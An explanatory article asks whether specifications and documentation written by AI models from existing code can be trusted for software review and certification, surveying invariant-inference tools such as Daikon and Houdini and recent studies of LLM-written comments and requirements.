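# Can AI-generated specifications of software be trusted as a basis for oversight?

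## What is a software specification, and what would trusting one involve?

A software specification is a statement of what a program does or must do. It may be a page of prose in a manual, a list of example inputs and outputs, or a set of logical formulas that a machine can check. In the textbook approach, engineers write the specification first and then build the program to match it. A person, an analysis tool or an AI model can also produce a recovered specification by taking a finished program whose description is missing or out of date and writing down what it does.

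Some authors would not call that a specification, because they reserve the word for a description of desired behaviour that exists before the code. Nimmer and Ernst rejected this restriction in *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*. Their tool inferred specifications by observing programs as they ran, and they saw no use in making the word depend on who wrote a formula, when, or in what state of mind. They compared this to chip making, where manufacturers test finished processors to find out how fast each one can run, then sell chips from a single batch under different rated speeds. The wider usage is convenient, but it makes one word cover both what a program does and what it should do, and much of the trouble with recovered specifications comes from confusing the two.

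AI has made this a practical question. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The figure covers lines that reach production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and the company considers it conservative because its tracing has gaps. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing gives a later figure of over 90% of code contributions in September 2026, but it doesn't define "contribution", as Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. Both figures describe one company that uses its own product heavily, so they don't measure the industry. Anthropic's finding that human review became a bottleneck as code was written faster is easier to generalise. If a model could read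 code and write a short, dependable account of it, people could review the account instead.

### From prose to proof

Anyone can read a specification in prose, but two people may read it differently. Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader expects 1, 2, 3, 4, with a single copy of the 2 kept, while another expects 1, 3, 4, with every 2 removed. Both readings fit the request, but a formal specification has to state which one is meant. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that turning informal requests into formal, checkable statements is the central problem for reliable AI-written code.

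The usual building blocks of a formal specification fit in a few lines of Python. This function finds the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    assert len(numbers) > 0                   # precondition
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
        # invariant: best is in the list, and
        # no number seen so far exceeds it
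    assert best in numbers                    # postcondition
    assert all(n <= best for n in numbers)    # postcondition
    return best
```

A precondition is what must hold before a function runs. Here the list must contain at least one number, because an empty list has no largest number. A postcondition is what the function guarantees when it finishes. Whoever calls the function must meet the precondition and can then rely on the postcondition. Bertrand Meyer, who designed the Eiffel programming language, named this arrangement "design by contract" in the 1980s. An invariant is a property that holds every time execution reaches a given point in the program, in this case the end of each pass through the loop.

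The simplest way to check whether code meets such statements is to run a test, which pairs one input with one expected output, such as the list 3, 9, 4 with the answer 9. A test is itself a very small specification, and passing it doesn't show that the code is correct for any other input. The `assert` lines above check more, since they can run each time the function does, including in live use. However, they slow the program a little and catch a violation only after it has happened.

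A verifier is a program that tries to prove that code satisfies a formal specification on every permitted input. For `largest`, it would show that the invariant holds after the first pass, that each further pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition once the loop has covered the whole list. The proof holds for lists of any length. Lahiri describes a kind of specification that goes further, written in a specialised notation and complete enough for a compiler to generate the program directly. 3DGen, an AI system built on that idea, has turned the prose standards for 20 network data formats into working parsers.

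A proof establishes only what the specification states. Suppose someone deletes the last `assert` and keeps the one requiring `best` to be in the list. A function that always returns the first item would then satisfy the postcondition and pass verification. A specification like this is called weak because, although true of the correct code, it requires so little that faulty code also satisfies it.

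Experts can also miss this weakness. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, and it forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list meets both conditions, because the specification doesn't require the result to include the common elements. An automated check found the gap, and changing one symbol, from "if" to "if and only if", closed it.

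### Accurate, complete, faithful to intent

People who say they trust a specification may mean that it is accurate, complete or faithful to intent. It is accurate if every statement in it is true of the current code. It is complete if it covers every behaviour that matters for its purpose. It is faithful to intent if it describes what the people responsible for the program want it to do, even if the code does something else or nobody has written that intent down. A specification can have any one of these qualities without the others.

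Take a shop that wants orders of 100 or more to ship free and otherwise charges 8. Its code reads:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total > 100:
        return 0
    return 8
```

The programmer typed `>` instead of `>=`, so a customer whose order comes to exactly 100 is charged a fee of 8 instead of nothing. The fee on every other order is right. Suppose three models each read the function and write a one-line specification.

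| Recovered specification | Fee on an order of exactly 100 | True of the code? | What the shop wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free above 100" | 8 | Yes | No |
| "Free at 100 or more" | 0 | No | Yes |
| "Large orders ship free" | Not stated | Yes | Yes, as far as it goes |

"Free above 100" accurately describes the code, and a manager who knows the shop's rule will see the bug when they read it. A new employee who does not know the rule will mistake the bug for company policy. If that employee then writes it into the requirements ("the fee must be 8 on an order of 100"), the result is a misled specification, which copies a bug from the code as if it were the intended behaviour.

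"Free at 100 or more" is wrong about the code only for an order of exactly 100. It is also what the manager expects to read, so the manager has no reason to look further and the bug stays hidden. But a checking tool can find the bug with this version, because it is faithful to the intended rule. Written as a postcondition and run against the code, it fails as soon as someone tries an order of exactly 100. The accurate version, "free above 100", passes every such check because it matches the code, bug included, though a person who knows the rule can spot the bug by reading it.

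"Large orders ship free" helps neither, because it would pass as true whether the code set the threshold at 50 or at 500.

Even the accurate version relies on ordinary English, in which "free above 100" suggests "and not otherwise". A literal translation into logic, "if the total is above 100, the fee is 0", holds for both the faulty program and the corrected one. Like the common-elements specification, it needs "if and only if" to distinguish the two programs.

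How much a specification must cover depends on who will use it. A customer may need only the threshold. An accountant also needs the fee of 8, and a developer may want to know that the function accepts a negative total and charges 8 for it. To look for omissions, someone can rebuild the program from the specification alone and compare the result with the original, a method called the round trip. A specification that covers everything can still be false. For example, it could give the threshold, the fee and the treatment of negative totals, and then add a members' discount that the code does not contain.

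Researchers use these words in conflicting ways, which matters when comparing their results. Nimmer and Ernst define accuracy as how closely a specification matches the code. Lahiri instead measures "soundness" against correct behaviour, as recorded in a set of tests, and a specification is sound if it accepts every right answer. The shop's rule supplies one such test, an order of 100 with a fee of 0. "Free above 100", read strictly, rejects that pair and so counts as unsound, although it describes the code perfectly. To measure completeness, Lahiri replaces the right answers with wrong ones and counts how many the specification rejects. A vague sentence about large orders scores low because it doesn't rule out a fee of 8 on an order of 100.

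### Why code alone cannot settle intent

Suppose a second shop runs an identical copy of `shipping_fee` but advertises free shipping on orders *over* 100. The code is correct for that shop. Any method that examines only the function and its behaviour must produce the same specification for both shops, so it cannot tell which of them has a bug. A longer analysis or more test runs would not help, because the program does not contain the shop's advertised policy. Nimmer and Ernst say that no checker can assess how well a specification reflects what the programmer intended. Lahiri, writing in the era of language models, reaches much the same view, that the user is the only final judge of a specification.

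Real code usually comes with clues about what it was meant to do, though. A comment above the function may read "free shipping from 100", or there may be a telling variable name, an old test, or the text of the checkout page. Lahiri argues that language models can use the meaning of such clues to overcome a limit of older tools, which rely only on what a program did when it ran. This is a real advantage, but the result is still an inference about what people intended, and the comment itself may be wrong.

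The same background knowledge can also do harm. A model that has seen many shops offer free shipping "on orders of 100 or more" might flag the `>` as suspicious, or it might pass over the symbol and write down the familiar rule, producing the version that hides the bug. A more useful output would state separately that the code charges 8 on an order of exactly 100 and that the comment above it promises free shipping from 100. Someone at the shop can then decide which is right.

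The shop's owner may never have thought about an order of exactly 100. In that case there is no intent to recover, and someone has to ask the owner to decide. TiCoder, a research system that Lahiri describes, asks such questions. It generates several candidate programs from one request, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a given output is right. For the shop, it would be useful to ask about an order of 100, since an order of 250 ships free under either rule.

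### What oversight asks of a specification

Nimmer and Ernst point out that no single specification of a program is best, because different tasks need different specifications and correctness is always relative to some standard. Overseeing software involves several such tasks, and a specification good enough for one may be inadequate for another.

Someone who only wants to understand a system needs accuracy above all. A support worker answering the customer who paid 8 on an order of 100 has to know what the code does. The faithful version would lead the worker to tell the customer that the charge was impossible. A specification used for understanding can also leave things out, as long as they don't bear on the question being asked.

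Finding faults is more demanding because a reviewer must compare what the code does with what it was meant to do. This requires an accurate account of the code that is precise where the code goes wrong, often in edge cases that a summary would drop. It also requires knowledge of the intent, which may come from memory, a contract or a published policy. A reviewer who learns the intent only from the recovered specification has nothing to compare that specification with.

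A specification must be detailed if reviewers are to use it to approve changes. If a programmer raises the free-shipping threshold from 100 to 150, "free above 100" has to become "free above 150", and a reviewer who compares the two versions will see the change. "Large orders ship free" would stay the same. Lahiri sees a place for specifications in code review because they can show the reviewer the intent behind a change, but adds that most programming consists of changing existing code, and that the intent includes everything meant to stay as it was. A reviewer who approves the new threshold is also approving, usually without saying so, that the fee remains 8.

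Certification is the most demanding use of a specification. A certifier vouches for a system to people who will read neither its code nor its specification, and may have legal duties about the evidence behind that judgement. To certify that the shop's fees match its advertised terms, an auditor needs an accurate account of the code that includes every case that affects a customer. The auditor also needs to get the advertised terms from the shop. If a model derived the "terms" from the code as well, the two documents would agree on an order of 100, and the auditor would not notice that the customer is wrongly charged 8.

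## What did earlier tools that infer specifications from programs achieve?

Tools that infer specifications from programs are much older than language models. Some record values while a program runs and generalise from them, while others analyse the code and try to prove possible properties of it. Their methods are simple enough that researchers could usually trace a wrong statement to its cause, so their results are a useful baseline for AI-written specifications.

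### How Daikon infers properties from runs

Daikon is the best known of these tools. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 1999) describes its method. Daikon first adds code to the program that writes the value of every variable in scope to a file each time execution reaches a chosen point, such as the start or end of a function. Someone then runs the modified program on a set of tests.

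For each of those points, Daikon has a list of templates, such as x is constant, x lies between a and b, x is no greater than y, x is a fixed combination of y and z, or a list is sorted. It fills in each template with every suitable set of variables, and each result is a candidate property. It also adds quantities that the program has no variable for, such as the length of a list or the sum of its first few items, so it can find relationships that have no template of their own. Daikon then checks the candidates against the recorded values and drops each one as soon as a value contradicts it. Most false candidates fail early, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

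The `shipping_fee` function from the previous section shows how this elimination works. Suppose its test suite contains five orders, and consider three of the candidates.

| Run | Total | Fee | "Fee is 8" | "Fee is less than total" | "Fee is 0 or 8" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | holds | holds | holds |
| 2 | 45 | 8 | holds | holds | holds |
| 3 | 100 | 8 | holds | holds | holds |
| 4 | 150 | 0 | fails | holds | holds |
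| 5 | 250 | 0 | dropped | holds | holds |
| Extra | 5 | 8 | dropped | fails | holds |

The five tests exercise every line of the function, yet "fee is less than total" holds in all of them. The property is false, because the shop charges 8 to ship an order of 5, and one more run with such an order would lead the tool to discard it. In run 3, the function charges a fee on an order of exactly 100, which the shop wanted to ship free. The recorded values don't show that this fee is a mistake.

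Some candidates fit the data by chance, so Daikon also estimates how likely each pattern is to be a coincidence. Suppose a variable always falls within a range of *r* whole numbers that includes 0, but is never 0. If every number in the range is equally likely, the chance of missing 0 in *v* observations is (1 − 1/*r*)^*v*. With a range of ten numbers, that chance is about 12% after 20 observations and just under 1% after 44. Daikon reports "never 0" only when the chance is below a threshold that the user sets. Ernst and colleagues used 1% in their paper, partly to show what spurious reports look like, but recommended a much lower threshold for real work because the tool may test millions of candidates. With only five orders in the shop's data, this filter would remove many of the patterns, and Daikon would report the rest as the specification.

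The researchers tested the method on programs from David Gries's textbook *The Science of Programming*, which derives each program from a formal specification, so they could check the results against known specifications. Daikon recovered every precondition, postcondition and loop invariant that Gries had stated formally in two chapters. For a program that sums an array, it also reported that the variable *n* equals the array's length, which the program depends on but Gries had left out of the formal conditions.

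The researchers ran that program on 100 random arrays, each with 7 to 13 elements, and Daikon reported that *n* lies between 7 and 13, which was a fact about their test data. When they drew the arrays from a different distribution with a wider spread of lengths, the reported precondition became *n* ≥ 0 and the output as a whole almost matched Gries's own specification. This is a good result, but the conditions were favourable. The programs were short and correct, and the researchers had added some of the templates because they helped with these examples.

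Ernst and colleagues also tried Daikon on a task closer to everyday work, modifying an undocumented 563-line C program that finds and replaces text. They wanted to add a new pattern operator, and they expected a certain loop to run at least once whenever the program handled a similar existing operator. But the property Daikon reported at that point allowed for the loop not running at all. They searched the recorded runs for such cases and found patterns too long for the 100-element array that held them, an error the program never reported. They acknowledge that they could have learned all of this through careful reading and other analysis. Still, the inferred property led them to the bug, because they had an expectation to compare it with.

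### Keeping only what a checker can prove

Flanagan and Leino (2000) took the other approach in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*. ESC/Java examines Java code without running it and warns of possible crashes, such as those caused by reading past the end of an array or using a missing object (a "null" value). It checks one function at a time, so it relies on written preconditions, postconditions and invariants for information about the rest of the program. Programmers were reluctant to write these, and without them ESC/Java produced a great many false alarms.

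Houdini guesses a large number of candidate specifications, inserts them into the program, runs ESC/Java, and deletes every candidate that the checker refutes. ESC/Java may have needed a deleted candidate to verify another, so Houdini repeats the cycle until a pass deletes nothing. The result is the largest set of candidates that ESC/Java accepts together. The candidates can be as crude as proposing both that an integer variable is negative and that it is at least 0, in which case the checker removes at least one of them.

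With the surviving properties in place, ESC/Java's warnings fell from 56 to 11 on a 500-line program, from 252 to 41 on a 2,000-line program, and from 1,250 to 545 on an 11,000-line program. These reductions depend partly on optimistic guesses that Houdini made about libraries it could not analyse, for example that their functions never return null. No one checks these guesses against the libraries' code, so a wrong one can hide a real error.

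When Flanagan and Leino investigated the remaining warnings, they kept asking why Houdini had not inferred some property that seemed obvious. Their interface therefore showed each rejected guess in grey, with a link to the line of code that had refuted it, and they found this the most important part of the display. If a function was supposed to receive only non-null values, the link from the rejected precondition led them to the place where another part of the program might pass it a null. A specification that lists only true properties would have omitted the rejected guess and its link.

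Nimmer and Ernst combined the two approaches, using Daikon to propose properties and ESC/Java to check them. They tried this on eleven Java programs, the largest with 1,031 lines of code, and edited Daikon's output until ESC/Java could prove both that the properties held and that the program would not crash. ESC/Java proved 530 of the 554 properties Daikon had reported, or 96%. They had to add another 55, so Daikon had found 91% of the properties in the finished specifications.

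Most of the 24 failures were true statements that ESC/Java was too limited to prove. Most of the 55 gaps were properties that Daikon had no template for. For example, when a queue is stored in an array, which slots should be empty depends on whether the queue has wrapped around the end of the array, and Daikon didn't try conditions that complicated.

Nimmer and Ernst obtained these percentages after writing tests for two programs that had none and extending the tests of eight others, with help from Daikon's output. ESC/Java also makes simplifying assumptions, such as that a loop runs at most once, so passing its checks is weaker evidence than a full proof. The specifications only had to be strong enough to rule out crashes. A stack that never crashes may still return the wrong item, so the 91% does not measure how much of a program's purpose Daikon captured.

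### Learning rules from common practice

Daikon describes values at a point in a program. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) aims to infer rules about the order in which programs call a library's functions. Its example is a server, which must open a socket (its connection to the network), attach it to an address, listen, accept connections, read and write data, and close the socket.

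Their tool records each call a program makes as it runs, with the values passed in and returned. It links calls that share a value, so that all the calls that use socket 7 form a chain, and extracts short chains around a type of call that the user has chosen. It then replaces the numbers with standard names, so that the chain for socket 7 looks the same as the chain for socket 10. A learning algorithm turns the chains into a diagram of which call may follow which, with each arrow weighted by how often programs took that step. The tool then removes the rarely used arrows, and the remaining diagram is the mined specification.

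Removing rare steps makes sense only if programs usually get things right or, as the researchers put it, if "common behavior is often correct behavior". Ignoring rare steps gives mining an advantage over Daikon, which drops a property after a single contradiction, even if a bug caused it. If a server fails to close its socket in one rare situation, most recorded runs will still end with a close, so the miner can learn that closing is required. A verifier can then use that rule to find the faulty path in the same program. But if the server never closed its sockets, the miner would learn that closing is unnecessary.

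The assumption failed in the researchers' own experiment. They recorded programs that use the copy-and-paste mechanism of X11, a windowing system whose manual sets out how programs should behave. One rule says that a program taking control of the clipboard must pass on the time of the event, such as a mouse click, that prompted it. When they trained the miner on all the programs, the miner did not find this rule, because the sample was small and several programs broke it.

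They then brought in an expert, who accepted one program's behaviour as correct, mined a rule from it, and checked fifteen other programs against the rule one by one, widening it where necessary. Four passed and needed no inspection. Of the eleven that failed, six were correct, which meant the rule was still too narrow, and two had bugs. The other three broke the manual's rule harmlessly by using the clipboard for private messages between programs, a use the manual did not cover. The final specification closely matched the manual, but the expert had decided at each failure whether the program or the rule was wrong.

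Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger test in *How Good Are the Specs?* They collected 182 rules that other researchers had written by hand from Java's documentation, and 17 that a later mining tool had produced. They then ran the tests of 200 open-source projects under a monitor that reported every broken rule, and inspected a selection of the reports to see which pointed to bugs.

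| | Written by hand | Mined |
|---|---|---|
| Rules monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| Violations they could classify | 640 | 190 |
| False alarms | 530 (83%) | 186 (98%) |
| Rules that led to any bug | 11 | 3 |

The mined rules performed this poorly even though the researchers had already set aside 206 of the original 223 because they were too large to understand, covered only graphical interfaces, or imposed an order on unrelated calls. The handwritten rules also caught three of the four real problems that the mined rules exposed.

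A reasonable programming habit can make a bad specification. An iterator returns the items in a collection one at a time, and one rule requires a program to check whether any items remain before it takes the next one. Careful programmers often do this, but a program that has just checked that a list is not empty can safely take the first item without checking again. Of the 154 violations of the handwritten rule that Legunsen and colleagues could classify, 150 were false alarms. A mined version of the rule had much the same problem, and it also flagged programs that checked twice in a row, which is harmless.

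The 98% false-alarm rate is a share of violations, not of mined rules, so one overly strict rule can add dozens of false alarms while a sound rule that nobody breaks adds none. The projects were also popular and passed all their tests, so they probably had fewer bugs to find. Some of the alarms still led the team to report 95 bugs, and developers had fixed 74 by the time of the paper. A later version of the study, by Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, put the number fixed or accepted at 76. But inspecting the violations and preparing the reports took an estimated 1,200 hours, and a reviewer given the mined rules without that help would have spent nearly all their time on correct code.

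### What better tests can fix

Many of the false properties came from the tests. In a companion paper, *Invariant Inference for Static Checking*, Nimmer and Ernst ran Daikon on the same small stack program with three test suites of different quality, so the differences in the results came from the tests.

| Test suite | Calls made to the stack | Reported properties that were correct | Needed properties that Daikon found |
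|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 32 | 54% | 52% |
| Small | 141 | 83% | 73% |
| Good | 2,783 | 100% | 95% |

The kind of test matters as well as the number of calls. Nimmer and Ernst found that tests of a whole system in use were better input for Daikon than tests written to probe the limits of a single function. The latter are good at catching bugs, but they make few calls and use unusual values, which skews a tool's inferences about what is typical.

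Tests in ordinary projects can be far from adequate for this purpose. Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues (2019), in *Are My Invariants Valid?*, picked 35 functions from large C# projects and had experienced programmers judge nearly 500 properties that Daikon inferred from the projects' existing tests. The programmers rated 30% as valid, 40% as incorrect and 30% as irrelevant to the function. In one project, Daikon reported that a counter is always 0 before the program adds to it, because the tests had never added to the same counter twice.

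The gap between this result and the 96% that Nimmer and Ernst reported has several causes. Nimmer and Ernst worked mostly with small, self-contained programs, improved the tests first, and counted what a checker could prove. The C# study took functions from large projects and used the projects' existing tests, so its figure is a more realistic guide to Daikon's unaided output for someone overseeing real software. Hellendoorn and colleagues doubt that more testing would close the gap, because large programs can be in too many states for any practical set of runs to represent.

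A tool can search for the missing tests automatically. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Feedback-Driven Dynamic Invariant Discovery*, built one that takes each property Daikon reports and searches the code for an input that would break it. They illustrate it with the control program for an aircraft-style wheel brake, whose initial tests set the pedal position to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Those six values cover every branch in the code shown in the paper. Daikon inferred from them that the position is never negative and always below 100, the value of another variable. The tool produced the inputs −1000 and 100, which ruled out both properties. Daikon then reported that the position is at most 100, and an input of 101 ruled that out as well.

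### What the code cannot supply

The brake example also shows a limit of better testing. The code accepts a pedal position of −1000, so "never negative" is false of the function on its own. But a real pedal may have no such position, and the engineers may have meant the function to receive only values from 0 to 5. In that case Daikon's original property was close to a precondition they wanted, and the extra test caused Daikon to discard it. Someone has to know about the pedal to tell whether the program must handle −1000 or should never receive it.

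The shop's order of exactly 100 is a clearer case. Even if someone added the shop's real rule to the list of candidates, Daikon would drop it at run 3 and a checker like ESC/Java would have to reject it, because both keep only what is true of the code. A miner that compared many shops might find that most of them ship such an order free, but it would also flag a shop that had deliberately chosen "over 100".

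Crashes are an exception because almost nobody wants a program to crash, so ESC/Java can check for them without a description of what the program is for. A wrong shipping fee doesn't cause a crash, and a tool can detect it only if someone specifies the correct fee.

Nimmer and Ernst came across two bugs while measuring Daikon. In one, Daikon reported that a list never contained null items when the program converted it to text. This was true only in the tests, but it led them to discover that the conversion failed whenever a null item was present. The other bug was in the stack program, which cleared each slot when it removed an item but not when it emptied the whole stack at once. Daikon's output lacked the property that unused slots are always empty, though it contained no false statement about them. The researchers noticed the omission because they had expected to see that property.

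## How accurate are AI-written descriptions of code?

Daikon and Houdini test every candidate property and discard the ones that fail. A language model that describes a program in prose writes sentences that fit the code it has read and the patterns in its training data, but nothing in that process checks them against what the program does. Unlike the older tools, though, it can describe what code is for. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models seldom invent features and more often misstate the conditions, defaults or limits of real ones.

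### What the model reads

Many errors occur because the model never received the relevant code. In *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments*, Guelman, Leal and colleagues (2026) gave models the body of a single Java method or class without the surrounding code, along with one worked example, and asked for a comment in Java's standard format. One method had a single line that stored a setting called `fixedInput`, and the model wrote that the method sets whether the input is fixed. According to the developers' comment, the program returns −1 for an unknown key when the setting is off. Turning it on makes the code faster but leaves the result for an unknown key undefined. The line the model received contained none of this information, so the model could only paraphrase the setting's name.

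An entire codebase is often too large to give a model at once. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) counted 653,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the source of ANTLR, a tool for building parsers. A graph of the dependencies between ANTLR's parts took only 56,000. To describe thousands of projects, they gave their models a condensed graph of each one, plus files such as the README and the list of external libraries, and left out the rest of the source.

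Other systems read the source in stages. The system that Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation* collects and numbers the files, then prompts a model to list the program's main concepts and the files behind each. It then prompts the model for the relationships between the concepts and the order in which a newcomer should learn them. The model writes a chapter on each listed concept, using its definition, its relationships and some code excerpts, so a concept missing from the first list gets no chapter. An ordinary program joins the chapters and adds links.

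Search is another way to choose what the model reads. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026) cut two programs into overlapping pieces of about 100 lines and let a model draw on a small random selection each time it wrote a requirement. A second agent then searched the whole codebase for evidence for or against that requirement. Splitting the code makes large programs manageable, but it can separate related code. If one piece sets a shop's shipping fee and another waives it for members, a model that retrieves only the first will describe the fee without the exception for members.

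How much useful detail a description keeps depends on the method used to write it. *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares four documentation tools. One of them, RepoAgent, maps dependencies across the whole codebase and uses the relevant context to describe each function, while another, DeepWiki, summarises whole modules. The researchers took descriptions of real features, blanked out technical details such as parameter names, and asked other models to fill in the blanks using each tool's documents. The correct answers came from the projects' pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other developers review before accepting.

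With no documentation, the answering models filled 18% of the blanks exactly. DeepWiki's documents raised this to 24%, the projects' human-written documentation to 26%, and RepoAgent's documents to 28%. The models received only excerpts selected by a search, so some of the missing details may have been elsewhere in the documents. Someone who relied on the same excerpts would still have lacked most of the details the test asked for.

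### How descriptions go wrong

Invented behaviour is the easiest error to recognise. Guelman and colleagues found an example in an AI-written comment on a method that always throws an exception and leaves a collection of data unchanged. The model wrote that the method replaces every entry in the collection and, in the same sentence, that it always throws an exception. The false claim was apparently based on the method's name.

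Such inventions are a minority of the errors that recent agents make. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva et al., 2026) tested seven agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on updating user documentation in real tasks from open-source projects. Of 1,267 edits audited, 6.1% contained fabricated content, such as a command option that doesn't exist, while 36.6% misdescribed something real. An edit with an error may still contain many correct statements. AI models did the grading, and project maintainers checked only part of the rubrics behind the benchmark's scores. Two of the researchers work for a company that builds documentation agents.

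A typical error was to drop a condition. One agent was documenting version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing and upgrading software on server clusters. It wrote that Helm 4 applies changes with a new method by default for both installations and upgrades. But software first installed with Helm 3 keeps the old method unless the user switches. The agent explained this further down the page, but a reader who stopped at the opening statement would be misled about the default. In about a third of the edits, Liu and colleagues found that the agent had stopped before reaching the decisive file and made a plausible assumption instead. In about a quarter, it had read relevant evidence but generalized too far from it.

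A description can also be true but omit a condition that matters. One method in Guelman and colleagues' sample sets how long a program waits before shutting down. The developers' comment explains that a task arriving during the wait is still accepted and restarts the wait. The model wrote only that the method sets the length of the wait. A reviewer trying to work out why a server won't shut down needs to know that new tasks restart it.

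Names in code can also cause errors. They can help a model infer what people intended, but the model may rely on them over the code itself. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in working functions with names from unrelated ones, without changing what the functions did. They then asked models to choose between the correct description and a description of the function that had supplied the names. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time with the original names, 99% with neutral placeholders such as `var0`, and 76% with the misleading names. GPT-3.5 fell from 93% with the original names to 52% with the misleading ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. These are old models, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. In a separate task, where models identified a variable's type, misleading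 names had little effect when nearby code determined the answer.

When the names in code are removed, a model can describe the individual steps but miss the program's purpose. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a Minesweeper program with names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`, and it summarised the game correctly. With the names replaced, it described the updates to a grid line by line and never identified the game. Across four models, scores for summaries of whole classes fell by 11 to 29 points out of 100, as judged by GPT-4o. Scores changed by less than 6 points on competition puzzles, where most names are only a letter or two long. The purpose of business software is often clear from its names but not from its logic. But in the shop's code, the name in `FREE_FROM = 100` might mislead a model into writing "free at 100 or more", even though the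 faulty `>` next to it excludes exactly 100.

A model can also describe the textbook version of a familiar algorithm instead of the code it was given. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) tested whether GPT-4's summaries changed when researchers planted small faults in programs. They deleted a line that advances a position counter in merge sort, a standard sorting method, and GPT-4 still wrote that the counter advances. In a lookup table, they changed a formula from size divided by capacity to size multiplied by capacity, and the summary still gave the division. Other summaries were so general that they fitted both the original and the faulty program. The researchers knew what they had changed, so they could check the summaries without relying on anyone's opinion of the writing. For someone looking for bugs, a summary of the textbook algorithm is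 worse than a vague one because it gives false assurance about the faulty line.

Models also restate implementation details as requirements. Korn and colleagues' system generated one such requirement from the code of the desktop client for Mattermost, a messaging application. If a user tries to open the folder of a downloaded file that is no longer where the program saved it, the program "should" mark the download as deleted and, where possible, open the general download folder instead. Korn and colleagues quote this as an example of cramming several behaviours into one requirement, but it also turns an observation about the code into an obligation. Mattermost's developers may have wanted this behaviour, or one of them may have written it as a stopgap, and it is impossible to tell which from the code. If the behaviour were a bug, the requirement would be a misled specification.

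### What human reviewers found

Guelman and colleagues evaluated AI-written comments on 142 classes and 273 methods from three widely used Java projects. They chose files created after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the developers' comments. Two of the researchers compared each GPT-3.5 Turbo comment with the original, consulted the code where necessary, and agreed on a score from 1 to 4.

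| Score | Meaning | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Equivalent to the original, or better | 58.8% |
| 3 | Needs minor changes | 21.4% |
| 2 | Needs major changes | 17.1% |
| 1 | Entirely incorrect | 2.7% |

The top group includes the 27.7% of comments that the reviewers considered better than the originals. Scoring independently, the reviewers gave the same score only some of the time (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), though they rarely differed by more than a point. They judged each comment against the developers' own, so a true comment that lacked detail could score 2, as the one about the shutdown wait did. The 41% of comments below the top score therefore include both errors and omissions. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, and Guelman and colleagues expect newer models to do better, though they did not have people score any newer model's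 comments.

The study also tested whether software could replace the reviewers. BLEU, a common automatic measure, counts the word sequences that a text shares with a reference. Comments that the reviewers thought better than the originals scored about 19 out of 100 on BLEU, while entirely incorrect ones scored about 26. This can happen because an improved comment adds material that the reference lacks, while a false one can reuse most of the reference's words.

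Korn and colleagues tried to build a public dataset of requirements linked to code, but instead reported why their method was not ready. Their system, running on GPT-5.4 mini, produced 188 requirements for the Mattermost client and a student-built app for hiring drivers. It presented 114 of them as well-worded requirements that the code implements. PhD students with experience in the field compared each of these with code excerpts that another agent had selected. They rejected 7 of the 114 (6.1%) as not implemented, 6 of which came from the student project.

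The study's control group gives reason to doubt that low error rate. The researchers also asked the model for requirements that the code did *not* appear to implement, and it wrote 41. The published figures imply that the evaluators judged 38 of these, about 93%, to be implemented, almost the same as the 94% they accepted among requirements the code was supposed to implement. Korn and colleagues conclude that the model could not reliably write an unimplemented requirement. The figures are also consistent with evaluators accepting claims too readily because they saw only the excerpts chosen to support them.

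The wording had more obvious problems. Of the 155 requirements that the model had tried to write well, 38 (24.5%) had faults such as ambiguity or several conditions in one sentence. According to one, the program shows a notification silently if the user has configured a sound, and stores the sound for later. This could describe either a single notification at the moment of configuration or every notification from then on. The evaluators often disagreed about which requirements were faulty (a kappa of 0.21), so two researchers drew up rules and settled the disputes. Korn and colleagues concluded that people must supervise the generation of requirements, and that one reviewer is not enough to judge the wording.

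### What AI judges found

Human reviewers checked 415 comments in one of these studies and 188 requirements in the other. To cover far more, Sas and colleagues had each of three openly available models write a statement of purpose, a list of requirements and an architecture document for each of 1,000 software projects. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, rated all 9,000 documents from 1 to 5 on several qualities.

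| Model that wrote the documents | Correctness | Right level of abstraction | Consistency | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 3.0 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The documents were better written than they were grounded in the code. The judge's instructions normally limited a score to 3 if there was a major defect, so average correctness scores of 3 or less suggest that the judge found serious unsupported claims in a large share of the documents. The low abstraction scores mean that requirements and architecture documents often repeated implementation details. Gemma wrote the shortest documents and scored highest for correctness, while the other two models' longer documents were only slightly more complete.

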